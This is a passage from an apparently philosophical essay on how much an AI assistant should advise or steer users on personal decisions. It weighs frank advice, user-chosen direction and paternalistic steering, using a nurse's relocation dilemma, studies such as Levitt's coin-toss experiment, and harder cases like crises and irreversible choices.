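Supporters of frank advice want everyone to have something like a friend who knows about hospital hiring and will say what they think. They assume that a capable adviser's opinion is useful evidence and that an adult can hear it and disagree. Under Anthropic's constitution, the nearest thing to an official statement of this position, Claude should give frank opinions and then respect the user's decision. Galley (2026) offers a philosophical reason for the position in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, though the book covers only moral questions. Galley argues that giving people reasons in order to change their minds is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If that is right, an assistant that saw a flaw in the nurse's plan and kept quiet to protect the nurse's autonomy would show the nurse less respect than one that pointed it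 out.

The position also depends on the advice being good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and compared two human replies to each, the top-voted one and another highly rated one, with replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve advising others, such as teachers, therapists, personal trainers and human resources staff. Without knowing who or what had written each reply, they ranked both models' replies clearly above the top-voted human ones, and the gap widened when they considered which reply would do the most good over several months. GPT-4o matched or beat the newer GPT-5 on nearly everything except sycophancy, so a model that does better on general tests is not necessarily a better adviser.

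The judges rated how good the advice looked, and nobody tested it by following it. Length may explain part of the result. In a subset of 25 posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top human replies 113. In a second experiment, a model revised the human replies, which grew to an average of 317 words, and another 49 judges then ranked them best overall, though revised GPT-4o replies still came first for long-term benefit. The subject matter is a larger limitation. Someone who asks how to stop putting off their coursework has usually settled on the goal and wants a method. The nurse is still deciding what goal to pursue, and Kumar and colleagues' results provide little evidence of how well a model advises on that kind of decision.

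An assistant may also not be entitled to speak like a friend. The philosopher George Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, argues that closeness can justify interference that would be wrong from a stranger, because close friends have a shared history, know each other well, and are vulnerable to each other. An assistant may hold a long record of what the nurse has typed, but only the nurse is vulnerable. A friend who tells the nurse to go will hear from the nurse if the move turns out badly, and may lose the friendship.

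The best reply is that friends need this special standing mainly when nobody has asked for their opinion. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) argues that persuasion is objectionable when it goes against a person's will, and the nurse who asks "Should I go?" has invited an opinion. People ask doctors and solicitors for frank opinions without being close to them. But the invitation covers only the question asked, so a nurse who asks about rents has not invited a view on what grown children owe their parents.

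### Give as much direction as the user chooses

If an opinion is acceptable because the nurse asked for it, perhaps the nurse should also decide how much direction the assistant gives. Anderson and colleagues take roughly this view and want users to choose the assistant's role. When the assistant pushes back, they want it to explain briefly why and let the user overrule it. OpenAI's Model Spec is partly consistent with this view, since it lets users override many of its defaults.

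People want different kinds of advice from AI. Cheng and colleagues studied donated chat histories and found that most of the donors wanted either help reaching their own conclusion or an equal balance between that and being told what to do. Kumar and colleagues asked 148 students to rank an ordinary chatbot, a structured "coach" and a warm "friend" as sources of advice on a personal problem. Students who trusted AI more tended to favour the friend, while those who trusted it less favoured the ordinary chatbot. Only a minority at any level of trust ranked the coach first.

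That last result complicates the case for letting users choose. Anderson and colleagues argue that people trust mentors and therapists because mentors and therapists are willing to say unwelcome things, but the role closest to that was unpopular with the students. The students may have been right about what would help them, or they may have chosen what sounded pleasant, which would give their choice the same weakness as a thumbs-up rating.

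People's requests in the moment seem to differ from what they want on reflection. Many of the donors wanted to use AI less as an oracle after seeing reports on their own habits, and some Claude users regretted sending messages they had asked it to write. But the donors were judging their general habits, and the regretted messages are a small and unusual sample. Nobody seems to have gone back to people a month after an ordinary request for a verdict and asked whether a verdict was what they had needed.

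Users could deal with the mismatch by choosing in advance. On a quiet Sunday, the nurse might tell the assistant, "If I ask you to decide anything big after a night shift, make me wait until I've slept." The nurse could still overrule this after a shift on Thursday morning, but would have to do so knowingly.

It isn't obvious, however, that the Sunday nurse's preference should take priority. People can form resolutions about self-reliance that they would be foolish to keep, and about half of the donors were content with how much they used AI. A more practical problem is that most people won't choose, since most weekly users in Enock and Margetts' survey leave even the tone settings alone. Under a rule of "as much direction as the user chooses", the developer's defaults would determine how much direction these people get.

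### Steer towards whatever makes users' lives go better

A developer who has to set a default could pick the one that does people the most good. Taken further, this becomes an argument for steering users' decisions. The argument is that people make predictable mistakes about important decisions, that an assistant could learn which way those mistakes usually go, and that it matters more for a person's life to go well than for them to make every choice without help.

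Paternalism has a long history in public policy. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasts defenders of coercive paternalism, such as Sarah Conly, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, with supporters of nudges, who would leave people free to refuse because people may have good reasons to. An assistant that can only talk is closer to a nudge. Anderson and colleagues also want to make people better off, by having companies train an assistant for users' long-term well-being, but only as a mode that people opt into. OpenAI opposes models pursuing their own view of what is good for people.

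Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2020) provides evidence that people err in a predictable direction. In January 2013, Levitt set up a website for people who were struggling with a decision. They picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and tossed a virtual coin to decide between making a change and leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later, and about 30% also named a friend or relative who could report on what they had done. The 22,511 usable tosses included 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 762 about moving.

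On important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were 11 percentage points more likely to make one. Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. That comparison alone proves little, because the people who changed may have differed in other ways. The coin gets round this, since chance decided who got which result:

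effect of changing = (difference in happiness between the two coin results) / (difference in the share who changed)

For important decisions, the effect on happiness was 2.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.4. Two months after the toss, the effect had been smaller and not statistically significant. Less important decisions had no detectable effect at either time. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release about the research, Levitt suggests choosing the change when you cannot decide, as a rule of thumb. An assistant that quietly favoured change whenever a user was torn would be applying that rule.

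The people in the experiment were unusual. Levitt recruited mostly through media connected with *Freakonomics*, the book he co-wrote, so participants tended to be young, male, highly educated and well disposed towards him. All of them were willing to consider letting a coin decide a serious question. The estimate also applies only to those whose behaviour the coin changed, who were presumably close to undecided. The evidence on the nurse's own question is weak. The six-month estimate for moving was 3.2 points, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or negative.

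The study's other weakness is that it relies on self-reports. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, partly because the study ended before some were due. People who followed the coin toss were also more likely to reply. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) used reports from friends and relatives to find that about 86% of them completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who had not followed it. And someone who has just left a partner because of a coin toss has a motive to say it was for the best.

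The formula magnifies small distortions of this kind because the coin changed behaviour by only 0.11. The estimate of 2.15 points is based on a difference in happiness of about 0.24 points between people with different coin results. If being urged to change made people report even 0.1 points more happiness, regardless of what they then did, the estimate would rise by about 0.9 points. The estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points out of ten, is too large to take literally. Levitt examined many possible biases and thought it unlikely that the happiness estimates were strongly biased. It seems reasonable to conclude that undecided people like these are often too cautious, but to put little trust in the exact size of the benefit.

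Even if every figure were right, the study would not support steering over frank advice. Levitt's participants chose to toss the coin and knew that it was random. An assistant could tell the nurse about the finding and its weaknesses, and leave the nurse to decide whether it applied. Steering differs from such advice only if the assistant favours change without saying so, or keeps pressing after the nurse has considered the finding and decided to stay.

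Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that continuing to press someone can be wrong even when every reason given is a good one. Giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to weigh reasons for themselves, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs. Suppose the nurse has thought for months and decided to stay, and the assistant brings up the parent's two falls for the fourth time. The falls happened and they matter, but a fourth mention treats the nurse as someone who failed to take in the first three. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, agree that giving reasons can wrong people, and argue that online settings can make this more likely, make it worse or extend it to more people. They add that a strong enough competing reason can justify such a wrong.

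A supporter of steering might answer that software can't insult anyone because it has no attitude of distrust. According to Tsai, we mainly resent the insult when friends treat us paternalistically, but when governments do, we mainly resent losing control over our own lives. An assistant resembles both, since it talks to one nurse about one parent and also applies a company's policy to everybody. Even if the nurse has no reason to feel insulted by a program, the loss of control is the same, and the people who designed it to keep pressing did distrust the nurse's judgement.

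Steering also needs a standard for what counts as better. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between judging people mistaken by a standard within their own outlook and judging them mistaken by one outside it. If the nurse cares most about colleagues and has overlooked how few they would see after moving, an assistant that points this out is applying the nurse's own standard. It applies an outside standard if it pushes the nurse towards the parent because a developer thinks families should live close together. Happiness, which Levitt measured, can also be an outside standard, since the nurse might accept being less happy to be with the parent at the end of life. Developers can't simply find out what users value by asking them at the end of a chat. Rahman and colleagues warn that the answers may partly reflect what the conversation itself brought to mind.

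### One adviser for everyone

An assistant's errors reach everyone who asks, whereas a friend who steers people affects only a few, so the effect on the group differs even when the risk to each person is the same.

Suppose 1,000 nurses each ask how long it will take to find a job, and each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 months. If each nurse has a different adviser and the errors are independent, most of the errors cancel when we average the forecasts. The typical error of the average is then 2/√1,000, or 0.06 months, which is about two days. If all 1,000 ask one assistant and it makes the same error for each of them, the errors don't cancel and the typical error of the average stays at 2 months.

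Real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes, because friends read the same newspapers and share the same customs. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, then for n people:

typical error of the average = σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

| Who advises the 1,000 nurses | Typical error for one nurse (months) | Typical error of the average (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Different advisers, independent errors | 2.0 | 0.06 |
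| Different advisers, correlation of 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One assistant, equally accurate | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One assistant, much more accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even a modest correlation between friends' errors removes most of the benefit of consulting many of them, so a much more accurate assistant is better for each nurse and for the group. If the friends' errors are fully independent, the assistant is still better for each nurse but makes the group as a whole less accurate on average.

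The average matters because the nurses affect one another. If all the forecasts are too short, hundreds of them may resign at once with too little saved and then compete for the same day-shift posts. If the errors are scattered, some nurses search longer than expected and others for less time, and the posts fill more evenly.

The argument is stronger for recommendations than for forecasts. If an assistant with a slight leaning makes each of the 1,000 nurses 5 percentage points more likely to move, that produces 50 extra moves. If 1,000 friends pushed just as hard, each in a random direction, the pushes would nearly cancel, and the net change would typically be one or two moves. Hiring records will eventually show that a forecast was wrong, but there may be no record that shows whether the 50 extra moves were a mistake.

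Shared errors are also harder for users to notice. A nurse who checks the forecast with a colleague may hear the same wrong answer because the colleague asked the same assistant, and take it as confirmation. But a developer that finds the error can correct it for everyone in one update, which isn't possible when bad advice comes from many different friends.

Using a different company's assistant may not help much. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's values in the same direction and by similar amounts. Yet the advice people then wrote did not become detectably more alike, whichever assistant they had used. When the researchers mapped the advice by meaning, the dilemma explained 81% of the variation and the type of assistance 0.6%. People had borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, which differed from one another.

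Comparing what users write could therefore fail to reveal a common influence. But Rahman and colleagues did not record which option people recommended, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the shift in values changed any decisions. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect some convergence.

Scale counts most heavily against steering, which applies the same deliberate push to everyone. It counts less against advice that depends on what each user values, because "move if the evenings matter more to you than seniority" will lead some nurses to move and others to stay. Scale doesn't justify vagueness, because if an assistant leaves out the night shifts to avoid influencing anyone, all 1,000 nurses will be missing the same fact.

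### The nurse and three harder cases

The table gives one reading of what each position implies in its pure form. Most people who hold one would allow exceptions.

| Case | Inform only | Frank advice | User's choice | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse asks, "Should I go?" | Gives the facts and the forecast | Adds an opinion | Gives whichever kind of help the nurse has chosen | Presses the option it expects to turn out best |
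| A user is in crisis | Lists places to get help | Urges the user to contact someone now | Holds back if the user wants no advice | Urges, and goes on urging |
| A user is about to make an irreversible mistake | Explains what the user can't undo | Says that it looks like a mistake | Warns as much as the user's settings allow | Presses until the user stops |
| A user says, "Just decide for me" | Declines | Gives its opinion and how sure it is | Decides | Decides, or refuses for the user's own good |

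The first three positions differ less in the nurse's case than they seem to. All three allow the assistant to give the facts and the eight-month forecast, and a nurse who is told that an opinion is available can ask for one. The positions differ more in the harder cases.

**A user in crisis.** A user writes that they can't see a reason to go on living. According to Tsai, most discussions of when paternalism is justified focus on how much harm the person faces and how impaired their judgement is. Both may be severe here. The assistant should urge the user to call an emergency number or a crisis line and to get someone to be with them, even if the user has asked for no advice. It would fail the user if it listed options without recommending one, or if it obeyed a setting they chose on a better day.

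The exception should be narrow. If the same user goes on to ask whether to leave a marriage, the crisis justifies putting the question off, but not answering it. The assistant also has to recognise a crisis correctly, since a nurse who is crying about a parent's fall may only want to talk. The comparison with Reddit doesn't show how well models advise people in a crisis, because Kumar and colleagues left out posts about acute crises.

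**An irreversible mistake.** A user is about to sell their home and put the money into a new partner's business, and will sign in the morning. The assistant thinks the sale is probably what the user wants, but sees a 20% chance that it is a mistake by the user's own standards, which would cost them £100,000. Suppose a week's delay would cost £1,000, and has a one in four chance of bringing such a mistake to light in time. The delay saves, on average:

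0.20 × 0.25 × £100,000 = £5,000

The assistant can therefore press hard for a week's delay without knowing whether the user should sell. This requires much less judgement than pressing for an outcome would, and the user still makes the choice. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* argues that some choices harm a person's future self in ways that would be wrong if they were done to somebody else, which is another reason to press. A user who sells tonight could have nowhere to live in three years, and that future self has no say in the decision.

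Delay is a good answer only when waiting does little harm. For a nurse whose parent may not live through the winter, waiting is irreversible too. Levitt's results also suggest that many people already wait too long. Two months after the toss, about half of those whose coin came up for change had made it, while three quarters of those whose coin came up against change had stayed put.

If the user hears the warning, waits the week and still wants to sell, the positions differ again. An assistant that advises frankly would say once more that it disagrees, then help with the paperwork. One that steers would look for another argument and would soon be doing what Tsai objects to. Anderson and colleagues also note that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist and disengage, so the extra argument may not work.

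**"Just decide for me."** Wanting someone else to decide is common and not always foolish. Levitt estimates that the coin toss changed about 13% of all the actions in his study, and infers that some people would rather hand over control, even to something arbitrary. He suggests they may be trying to avoid regret. Handing over the decision can also be sensible when two options are nearly equal, because a wrong choice then does little harm and another month of worry may do more. If an assistant refuses to decide for such people, they may leave the choice to chance instead.

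People may assume that an assistant's verdict is based on knowledge, which they wouldn't assume of a coin toss. A nurse who hears "go" may believe there was a good reason to go and stop looking for signs that there wasn't. The assistant can reduce this risk by saying how close the decision was when it gives its verdict: "Go. I think it's nearly even, and I'd say stay if your colleagues matter to you more than you've told me."

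The assistant could also decide something smaller than the nurse asked. "Ask for the six-month career break on Monday" is a real decision, and it settles the question for now. It also suits deference much better than a resignation, because the nurse can reverse a break and will know far more by the end of it. If the nurse calls this a dodge and asks again, frank advice and user choice both favour a plain answer. If the nurse asks for a decision every evening for a month, a frank adviser would answer and mention the habit, while an assistant that simply followed the user's choice would keep deciding.
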